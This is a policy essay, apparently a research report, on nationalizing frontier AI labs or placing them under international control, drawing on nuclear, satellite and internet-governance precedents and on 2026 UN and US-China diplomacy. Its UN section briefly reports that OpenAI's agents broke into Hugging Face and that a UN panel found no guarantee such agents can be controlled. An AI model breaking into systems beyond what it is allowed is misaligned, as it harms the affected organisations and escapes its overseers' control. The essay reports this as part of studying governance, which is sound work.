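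Checking an agreement would be easier if superintelligence projects looked different from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman expect them to, but this has become doubtful because the most capable systems of 2026 are commercial products that run in the same rented data centers as other software. A national takeover could help, since Chinese inspectors might find it easier to watch one government project than several companies, and a government that controlled all frontier training could promise to stop it. A law binding private labs could support the same promise, but inspectors would have more sites to visit.

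Inspections could also reveal too much. In the race model, when enmity is highest, the danger is greatest if every team knows how capable the others are. If China learned from an inspection exactly how far behind it was, the danger could therefore increase, unless both sides had also agreed to stop developing AI beyond some level. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting AI systems carry out the inspections and report only whether a facility had broken the rules, though they call this idea speculative.

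### The United States and China in late 2026

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Eight weeks later, officials still had to settle how the channel would work, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported.

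The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to a fuller quotation in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between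 Joe Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

But "involved" is a weak requirement, since a person who approves every target in two seconds would meet it. China's account of the meeting was also more general. It promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which reported no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that commits neither side to much. Even a strict rule about military decisions would leave both countries free to build more capable systems as fast as they liked.

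The United States was trying to keep its lead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Exporters now need licenses to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In the race model, a successful chip ban increases both the lead and the enmity, so it could make the leader more or less careful. Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

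Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A takeover of the American labs during those talks would be badly timed.

Neither government has merged its labs, though both interfere with them. The June export-control order showed that Washington could shut off a model. According to Zvi's April newsletter, *AI #166*, the White House had already in effect vetoed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120, partly because officials feared the government itself might not get enough use of the model. In the same period, Google agreed to let the military use its AI for any lawful purpose and to change or remove safety barriers on request.

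These measures affect who uses the models and on what terms, but they don't determine what the labs train. In *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in June Trump described a "partnership" with AI companies. That wouldn't necessarily stop the companies from competing with one another either.

According to Zvi's *AI #161 Part 2*, China prevented the founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, from leaving the country and then blocked Meta from buying the company. This shows that Beijing wants to keep AI talent and technology out of American hands, but it is weak evidence of a Chinese project to build superintelligence. Chinese developers also continue to publish the weights of some of their best models, and it would be odd for Beijing to allow this if it considered them decisive weapons. If Washington took over its own labs to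 win a race, Chinese officials who wanted to stop the publication of weights would have a much stronger case.

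## What happened when earlier technologies were put under public or international control?

Four precedents are especially useful: the American atomic monopoly, the failed plan to hand atomic technology to the United Nations, the satellite consortium Intelsat, and the internet's naming system. In all four, a government had paid for or controlled much of the technology before the transfer began. Private companies built today's frontier AI, so these cases are better evidence of what happens after a handover than of how to carry one out.

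### From the Army to a civilian commission

At the end of the Second World War, the US Army ran the American atomic program. The first bill to settle the program's future provided for military oversight, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against the bill (National WWII Museum, *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Congress chose a civilian agency instead, the Atomic Energy Commission. President Truman signed the law on 1 August 1946, and the commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

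The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the president to transfer all the government's atomic weapons, plants, patents, contracts and technical information to the Atomic Energy Commission. It also transferred to the Commission all fissionable material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. After that, only the Commission could own such material or a plant able to make enough of it for a bomb. Private owners and people whose patents the act revoked received just compensation. The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

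Most of the workforce never joined the civil service. The act let the Commission hire contractors, so General Electric and Union Carbide ran plants for it and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. People the Army had already cleared could keep working while the FBI reinvestigated them. These arrangements kept experienced teams together.

The secrecy rules covered "restricted data", which meant all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Anyone who revealed such data to harm the United States could face execution. The definition applied no matter who had produced the information. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had used only unclassified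 sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A similar law for AI could stop researchers outside the government's project from publishing their own ideas.

Britain had helped build the bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate during and after the war. That cooperation ended in 1946, as Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. In April Truman told the British that he took the promise to cover only basic science, not help with building plants. The act then banned exchanging information about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Britain built its own bomb, tested it in 1952 and regained close American cooperation only in 1958.

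The American nuclear stockpile grew under civilian control. The president had to approve bomb production at least once a year, and successive presidents did. The United States had about ten bombs when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and more than 31,000 in 1967. The armed forces also had a strong position, since one of their members had to head the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons division, and a military committee could object to the Commission's decisions and have the dispute taken to the president.

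The US government's monopoly on nuclear reactors lasted eight years. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, explains that after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, the United States had less need for extreme secrecy and more need for allies. Republicans in Congress also favored private ownership. A 1954 act let companies own reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission.

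The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote the nuclear industry and protect the public from it. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own reactor experts said they doubted its assurances about emergency cooling systems. Critics accused the agency of playing down the danger to help the industry. Congress voted in 1974 to break it up, partly because of this double role and partly because it wanted one agency for all energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and weapons.

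People who lived downwind of the Atomic Energy Commission's bomb tests in Nevada had little recourse. The Commission had assured them that the fallout was not dangerous. In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn them, but an appeals court overturned the ruling three years later because the government is immune from lawsuits over policy judgments.

The transfer was much easier than the takeover of an AI lab would be, because the government was mostly moving its own property from one department to another. It had no shareholders to buy out and no millions of customers to keep serving. The Commission's later problems arose mostly because it built weapons, sponsored the industry and judged its own safety, rather than because of how it had acquired the technology.

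### The offer to the United Nations

While Congress debated who should control atomic energy in the United States, the US government was preparing an offer to other countries. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Dean Acheson of the State Department led the committee that worked on the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee's five technical advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos.

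The advisers first tried to design an inspection system. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), later known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, concluded that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to make a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a country intended to do with its plants. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the plant's operators, but people that good would not want a job policing other people's work. And as long as each country had its own plants, its neighbors would suspect it of cheating, which would give them a reason to cheat too.

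*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease all the useful uranium and thorium in the world. Uranium was a good point of control because no chain reaction could start without it. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research. Inspectors' work would be much simpler, since any country running its own dangerous plant would clearly be breaking the rules. The Authority would also do research, to attract good scientists and to recognize new ways of making a bomb.

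A country could still seize an Authority plant on its territory. According to Wu, the advisers thought the country would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to go to war. With an international AI project, other countries would get much less warning. A government that seized a data center with a finished model inside could run the model almost at once, unless the project had encrypted the weights or could disable the chips remotely.

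Under the plan, the United States would give up its advantage in stages. It would first share enough science for other governments to understand the plan, then hand over control of raw materials and plants. It would explain how to build a bomb only at the end. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb program. The report did not say when the United States would stop making bombs.

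Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the offer. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but added that countries that broke the rules, for example by seizing a plant, would face certain punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

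Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then set up a system to check compliance. The veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have had to disarm before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

On 30 December the UN commission adopted a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote was 10-0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, judges that the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the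 Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

### Why the plan failed

Stalin may never have meant to accept any plan for international control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his correspondence, notes that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, he had started a crash program to build a bomb. In November 1946 he approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposal. But a scientific adviser had warned the month before that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification, so Stalin may have wanted only to improve its position in the debate. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

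Wu pays more attention to the American terms. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreigners manage plants on its territory and abandon its program while the United States still had bombs. American officials designed a system that would be hard to cheat and gave little thought to what the Soviet government could accept. They also thought they had plenty of time, estimating that the Soviet Union would need 5 to 25 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union had one three years after the talks began. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll, which surely did not make its offer more convincing.

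Another explanation is that the United States had come to depend on the bomb. By April 1946 the Army had discharged nearly seven million people, while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe, and the bomb made up for the smaller army. Wu quotes Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official, who believed that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked".

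Bechhoefer also criticized the fight over the veto, because it gave the Soviet Union a reason to reject the plan that had nothing to do with controlling atomic energy. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might decide some matters by majority vote, and he thought the Americans missed a chance to find out what that meant. Removing the veto would have achieved less than Baruch hoped, because punishing a great power that had seized an atomic plant would probably have meant war, and a vote in the Security Council would not have made that war much easier to fight.

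Stalin's own bomb program seems the most important of these explanations. Because of it, better American terms probably would not have produced an agreement, though Gromyko was recalling events from decades earlier. But the United States did not offer terms that would have tested Stalin's intentions, and it might have hesitated if he had said yes.

The bargain would be even harder to strike with AI. In 1946 one government had the technology and could offer to give it up. The US government does not own the American labs, and handing them to an international body would not affect Chinese labs. Several countries would have to make the offer together.

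### The agency that followed

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, under which governments would donate some of their fissionable material to an international agency that would help other countries use it for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. It carries out inspections and promotes civilian nuclear technology, but it does not own the world's uranium or run its dangerous plants. It never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower described.

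Most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's authority to inspect comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs. The arrangement is unequal, but it required much less of the great powers than the Baruch Plan would have.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. International inspections are part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the high cost of a weapons program. Inspections work less well against a government determined to cheat. Iraq accepted inspections in the 1980s while secretly working on a bomb at undeclared sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a weapon four years later.

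AI could be harder to inspect than nuclear technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an argument by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that nuclear technology has a visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Oppenheimer and the other advisers had a similar worry about atomic plants and proposed to solve it through international ownership. An authority could have owned every dangerous atomic plant without taking over the rest of the economy, but owning every computer able to run a dangerous AI model would mean owning a large part of the world's data centers. Owning only the few sites big enough to train a frontier model would be more realistic, but the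 authority would then have no control over copies running elsewhere.

### Intelsat

In July 1962 AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, paid NASA to launch its communications satellite, Telstar. Seven weeks later President Kennedy signed a law that gave the American part of a global satellite system to a new private company, Comsat. Telephone companies could own up to half of Comsat, and other investors could buy the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. AT&T kept its satellite and became Comsat's largest shareholder, but it lost the chance to build its own world network. Of these cases, this is the closest parallel to restraining a leading AI lab, though Congress acted before AT&T had a large satellite business to lose.

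In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to own and run communications satellites jointly. Each country chose a telecommunications body to invest for it, usually the state post and telephone agency. The founders based each member's share on forecasts of its telephone traffic, and that share determined how much it invested and how many votes it had. Comsat, the American member, started with 61 percent and also managed the system.

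Important decisions needed a majority at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the biggest member's share. Comsat, the biggest member, held 61 percent at the start, so the threshold was 73.5 percent. Comsat therefore needed some support from other members to make an important decision. The others held only 39 percent among them, so they could decide nothing without Comsat.

They accepted this partly because the terms were temporary. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, and Intelsat's own staff gradually took over management from Comsat. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to around a quarter in the 1980s.

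The United States had a practical reason to share power over satellite communications. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so Comsat, the American satellite company, could not connect New York with Paris unless the French agreed. An AI company can sell its model in France over the internet without a French partner. It depends on Taiwan for chips, but Taiwan sells them without requiring a say in how the labs are run.

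Intelsat also never included the most sensitive satellites. The US military had its own. The Soviet Union started a rival organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. Even allies resented their dependence on American rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their communications satellite Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition strengthened the case for a European rocket, and the first Ariane flew in 1979.

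Competition eventually ended the consortium. In 1984 President Reagan decided to allow private American rivals, and a few years later fiber-optic cables began to carry calls across the Atlantic. Intelsat, which by the end had more than 140 member states, was slow to respond. In 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it privatized, which it did in July 2001. A small intergovernmental organization remained to protect service to poorer and more remote countries. Private investors bought the company in 2005, and the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought it in 2025.

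Intelsat connected much of the world for more than three decades, so a consortium of states can run advanced technology. But its members mostly wanted the same thing, cheap and reliable calls, whereas members of an AI consortium might disagree about whether to build the next model at all. Tying votes to use, as Intelsat did, would also give the least power to countries that use little AI but could still lose jobs to it or be harmed by an accident.

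### The internet's names

When someone types a web address, computers look up the number of the machine they need to reach. The root zone, at the top of this system, is a short list of the organizations in charge of endings such as .com and .uk. For years the computer scientist Jon Postel looked after the internet's names and numbers from a university institute in California, under US government contracts.

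In January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of eight of the 12 other computers that distributed the root zone and asked them to copy it from his machine instead of the government's usual source, and they did. He called it a test and reversed it after a White House adviser objected. For a few days Postel, whom the other operators trusted, had more practical control over the root zone than the government that paid him.

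Later that year a new California nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the work under a contract with the Commerce Department. The US government expected to end its role by September 2000 but kept extending it. Other governments objected to one country supervising a system everyone used, and some wanted a UN agency to supervise it instead.

In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden began to reveal American surveillance, the Commerce Department said it was ready to give up its oversight of the internet's domain name system, which was managed by a nonprofit called ICANN. It ruled out any plan that would put governments or an intergovernmental body in charge. Engineers, companies, campaigners and officials then spent two years writing new rules that gave groups representing different kinds of internet users and businesses the power to reject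 ICANN's budget and remove its directors. Congress delayed the handover through spending laws, and four states sued to stop it. A federal judge refused to block it on 30 September 2016, and the government's contract with ICANN expired that night.

When US government supervision of ICANN ended in 2016, the organization did the same work the next day, and ordinary users noticed nothing. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domains, such as .ru, from the internet's root zone. ICANN refused because it considered itself a neutral technical body. Whether or not the refusal was right, a government supervisor that was at war or allied with one side might have decided differently.

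This transferred oversight to ICANN, which had already been doing the job for 18 years. The root zone is also public, and its authority depends on network operators around the world choosing to use the same copy. Model weights, by contrast, are valuable partly because the lab keeps them secret, and running them doesn't require worldwide agreement. ICANN is therefore a possible template for a body that sets shared technical standards, but a poor one for a body that owns a frontier model.

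### Which lessons apply to AI

| Case | Military value | Holders at the start | Ease of inspection | Private ownership at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic energy | Very high | The US government | Easy at home, since the state owned the plants | Very little, though contractors ran the plants | A state monopoly, private reactors from 1954 and a breakup in 1974 |
| UN atomic plan | Very high | The United States, with a Soviet program under way | Hard without international ownership | Very little | No agreement, then a narrower inspection agency |
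| Intelsat | Moderate, and the US military had its own satellites | The United States led, and the Soviet Union also had rockets | Easy, since members ran the ground stations | Some, including AT&T's Telstar | A working consortium, private from 2001 |
| Internet naming | Low | One operator under US oversight | Very easy, since the root zone is public | Some, under government contracts | Nonprofit control without US oversight from 2016 |
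| Frontier AI in 2026 | High and rising | Several labs, mostly American | Large data centers are visible, but copied weights are not | Almost complete | Undecided |

The United States shared or gave up control where the military stakes were low or where it could keep the military part for itself. Four cases can't establish a rule, but these are discouraging for anyone who hopes a government would take over a lab and later pass it to an international body. The lab would become harder to give away as it became more useful to the armed forces.

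Excluding allies has also backfired. Britain built its own atomic bomb after the United States stopped sharing, and the limits on Symphonie encouraged Europe to build the Ariane rocket. Training a competitive AI model may be too expensive for most countries, but they can download Chinese models, an alternative Britain didn't have in 1946. An American project that excluded its allies might therefore lose influence over them quite quickly.

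Temporary arrangements need a fixed next step. Baruch promised that the United States would give up its atomic bombs once controls were adequate, but he did not say what would count as adequate. The US government planned to give up control of the internet's naming system within two years, but took 18. Intelsat did better because its founders had agreed in advance when to negotiate permanent terms, although the negotiations still took years. A treaty to share AI would have to specify which event triggers each transfer and who decides that it has happened.

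The Atomic Energy Commission's breakup supports separating the builder of AI from its safety regulator. Congress could separate the two in the law authorizing a takeover, instead of waiting 28 years as it did with the Commission.

Control of a scarce physical ingredient, such as uranium, is a weaker precedent for AI. Advanced chips are like uranium in that they have few producers and are hard to hide in large numbers, so a body that tracked them could notice a new frontier training run. But a stolen model, unlike stolen uranium, can be copied, and the copies could spread even if inspectors accounted for every chip.

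## Could the United Nations or a group of states own and run it?

The United Nations could lawfully own a frontier lab, but only if the lab's home country allowed the transfer and member states funded it. In 2026 the United States opposed far weaker forms of international control, and the UN was close to running out of cash. A smaller group of states could raise the money more easily and guard the model weights better. But it would leave most of the world without a vote, and the country hosting the computers could seize them.

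### What the UN can order

The General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. Under the UN Charter, it can create new UN bodies, set the organization's budget and recommend almost anything to governments, but it cannot order a government or a company to hand over property. It could vote to set up a UN AI laboratory, but the laboratory would have no model or chips, and only as much money as members agreed to pay.

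Once the Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can give orders that all UN members must carry out. A decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

The Council has used this power over dangerous technology before. Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and a similar resolution could require every country to protect model weights from theft. The Council went further in 1991, when it ordered Iraq to give up its weapons-grade nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which removed it from the country. That is probably the closest the UN has come to taking a technology away from a government. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto, while the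 United States and China, where nearly all the frontier labs are, could each veto such an order against their own labs.

States could instead create a new agency by treaty, but a treaty binds only the countries that join. For the United States to join, the president would have to support the treaty and 67 senators would normally have to approve it. If all 56 Democratic senators that Wiblin counts voted in favor, the treaty would still need 11 Republican votes. Members can also leave, as the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice.

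### What the UN can afford

The United Nations (2025) put its regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion, after cutting its resources by about 15 percent. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the same year, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. That is about 210 times the UN's budget. Not all of this spending is for AI, but much of it pays for the chips and data centers that a UN lab would also need.

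The UN could not buy a lab either. Anthropic's fully diluted value on its first day of trading was $1.8 trillion, more than 500 times the UN's annual regular budget.

The UN does not receive even its current budget in full. Members owed a record $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session* (2026). In July 2026 the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that cash for the regular budget would run out by the end of August unless more came in. He expected the United States, the largest contributor, to end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more (Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026)). Secretary-General António Guterres proposed another slight cut for 2027, to $3.3 billion (allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief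 Says* (2026)).

A UN lab could have its own funding, as peacekeeping does. It could also ask for donations, which pay for most of the World Food Programme's work. But the World Food Programme expected to lose about 40 percent of its income in 2025, when the United States and other donors cut their aid. A frontier lab that lost that much in a year would have to stop training new models.

### What the UN has now

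In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which can inspect a lab or stop a training run. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who do not represent their governments. They publish an annual report assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which is meant to inform policy but not recommend it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners compare their approaches. Neither body's mandate covers military AI, which includes some of the uses that worry governments most.

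China welcomed the two bodies as a significant step forward (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The United States objected when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026.

The panel has already done useful work. As the Assembly met in September 2026, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The panel found no guarantee that people can reliably keep such agents under control, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reported. But it can only assess evidence others have gathered, so it depends on what labs and outside investigators disclose.

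The two bodies could give a future agency scientific advice and a place to negotiate, but they are far from able to run a company with thousands of engineers.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI and international security. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the first Council meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Altman, Amodei, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

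Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should help shape them (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He also said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). His actual requests were much more modest than sharing control of OpenAI, which these remarks might seem to offer out of context.

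| Speaker | What he asked governments for |
|---|---|
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing warnings |
| Amodei | Narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control |
| Bengio | A shared definition of AI incidents, a common reporting system, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |

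The table follows Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). None of these requests would give the UN shares in a lab, a copy of its weights or the right to approve its next model. The company heads wanted governments to agree on rules, and their companies would have kept owning and running everything. Such rules would also bind competitors, which makes them attractive to a company that wants to be careful without falling behind.

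Bengio went further than the executives by calling for governments to license frontier AI as they license nuclear power (Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). He also told the Council that the companies can slow down, rejecting their claim that they would do so if competition allowed it (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe, though he added that the risks were bigger than any one company (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)).

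The United States has refused even common rules for AI, including a common testing standard, so it will not give the UN a lab. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concerns about controlling AI were no reason to slow it down or constrain it with new global governance structures, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

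China was friendlier to the UN, but it did not ask for UN ownership either. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He urged governments to promote open-source models, which is China's approach (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). A UN lab that kept the most dangerous weights to itself would conflict with that approach, since Chinese companies gain users abroad by giving their weights away. Delangue told the Council that his company, Hugging Face, had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

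Other governments wanted stronger oversight than the two largest AI powers did. The day before the meeting, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds (Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put global safety standards at the center of the G20's work in 2027. These are plans for a regulator, and none of the countries proposed that the UN build AI.

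### Whom the UN speaks for

The UN's best claim to legitimacy is that almost every country belongs to it. People outside the United States have no vote on an American national project, but nearly all of them have a government with a seat in the General Assembly. Those governments care about AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

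However, each member state has one vote, whatever its population. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority of the members voting, and the 129 least populous members, two-thirds of the total, together have less than a tenth of the world's people.

Many of the governments that vote at the UN were not freely elected. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research center that measures democracy, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in its 2025 report. An autocrat's ambassador can vote for a UN AI project in the name of people who never chose the autocrat and may fear what he would do with better surveillance. A useful test is Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the continuing consent of democratic states. A large majority in the General Assembly might meet it, but only if most of the world's democracies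 voted with the majority.

The Security Council is even less representative. The Stimson Center notes that the Council's permanent membership reflects the world of 1945. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. If the Council supervised the lab, the five permanent members could use their vetoes to protect any official or project they favored.

People harmed by a UN lab would also find it hard to hold anyone accountable. In 2010 UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued the UN in New York, and in 2016 a federal appeals court upheld its immunity. The UN apologized later that year but never accepted legal liability. Someone whose hospital lost power because of a UN model would probably fail in court too, but could at least sue the developer if the model were OpenAI's.

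The UN therefore has a stronger claim than any single country to decide what nobody should do with AI, such as build biological weapons. Its claim to run a lab is weaker, because that involves thousands of quick, technical and often secret decisions that 193 governments could not follow closely. The General Assembly could appoint a small board to make them, but most people would then have about as little influence over the decisions as they do now.

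### Five designs for a consortium

A consortium could leave out countries that refuse to cooperate and give more votes to those that contribute more. The table compares five designs. Some details of the proposals that borrow from an existing organization come from that organization.

| Design | Members | Votes | Site | Access | Funding | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | States that sign the agreement | Shared among members | Highly secure facilities | Fair share of the benefits for members | Member states | Members ban all other advanced AI development |
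| US-led allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | The United States leads | Guarded facilities for the largest training runs | Advanced chips for members | Governments and companies | Countries without approved rules get no advanced chips |
| Forethought's Intelsat-based model | A group of democracies | Fixed, unequal shares | Intelsat is little guide, since its satellites were in orbit | Benefits for outsiders as well as members | In line with shares, as at Intelsat | Influence over the chip supply, and rewards for outsiders that cooperate |
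| "CERN for AI" | Mainly European states in the best-known versions | One per state, as at CERN | A shared campus, or several | Published research, as at CERN | By national income, as at CERN | No power over outsiders |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Eventually all the main AI powers | A small executive at first | A few secure sites with most frontier chips | Shared, with monitoring of use | Member states | The organization and its members can each halt dangerous work |

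Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the first design in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, while private companies could go on making narrower systems. This deals with the race directly, because nobody outside the consortium could lawfully compete. But it depends on a worldwide ban, and *Multinational AGI Consortium* says that it does not address whether such a ban is politically feasible. Transferring one lab's technology would be easier than getting every other lab to stop developing advanced AI, which the plan also requires.

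In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge designed the US-led partnership as one of four connected institutions. Countries would first regulate their own labs, and an international agency would check their rules. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The partnership would start with a pilot project, raise its spending if the pilot worked, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. This gradual approach is more realistic than a sudden transfer, and governments could abandon the pilot cheaply if it failed. But the labs might have grown too powerful or valuable to absorb by the time the partnership was ready.

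Belfield expected frontier training to keep needing huge, visible data centers. He estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips, about 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He accepts that his plan would make much less sense if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed far fewer chips, because controlling the chip supply would then no longer determine who built frontier AI.

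Forethought's Intelsat-based model, with its fixed votes and time limit, puts more emphasis on dividing power among the members.

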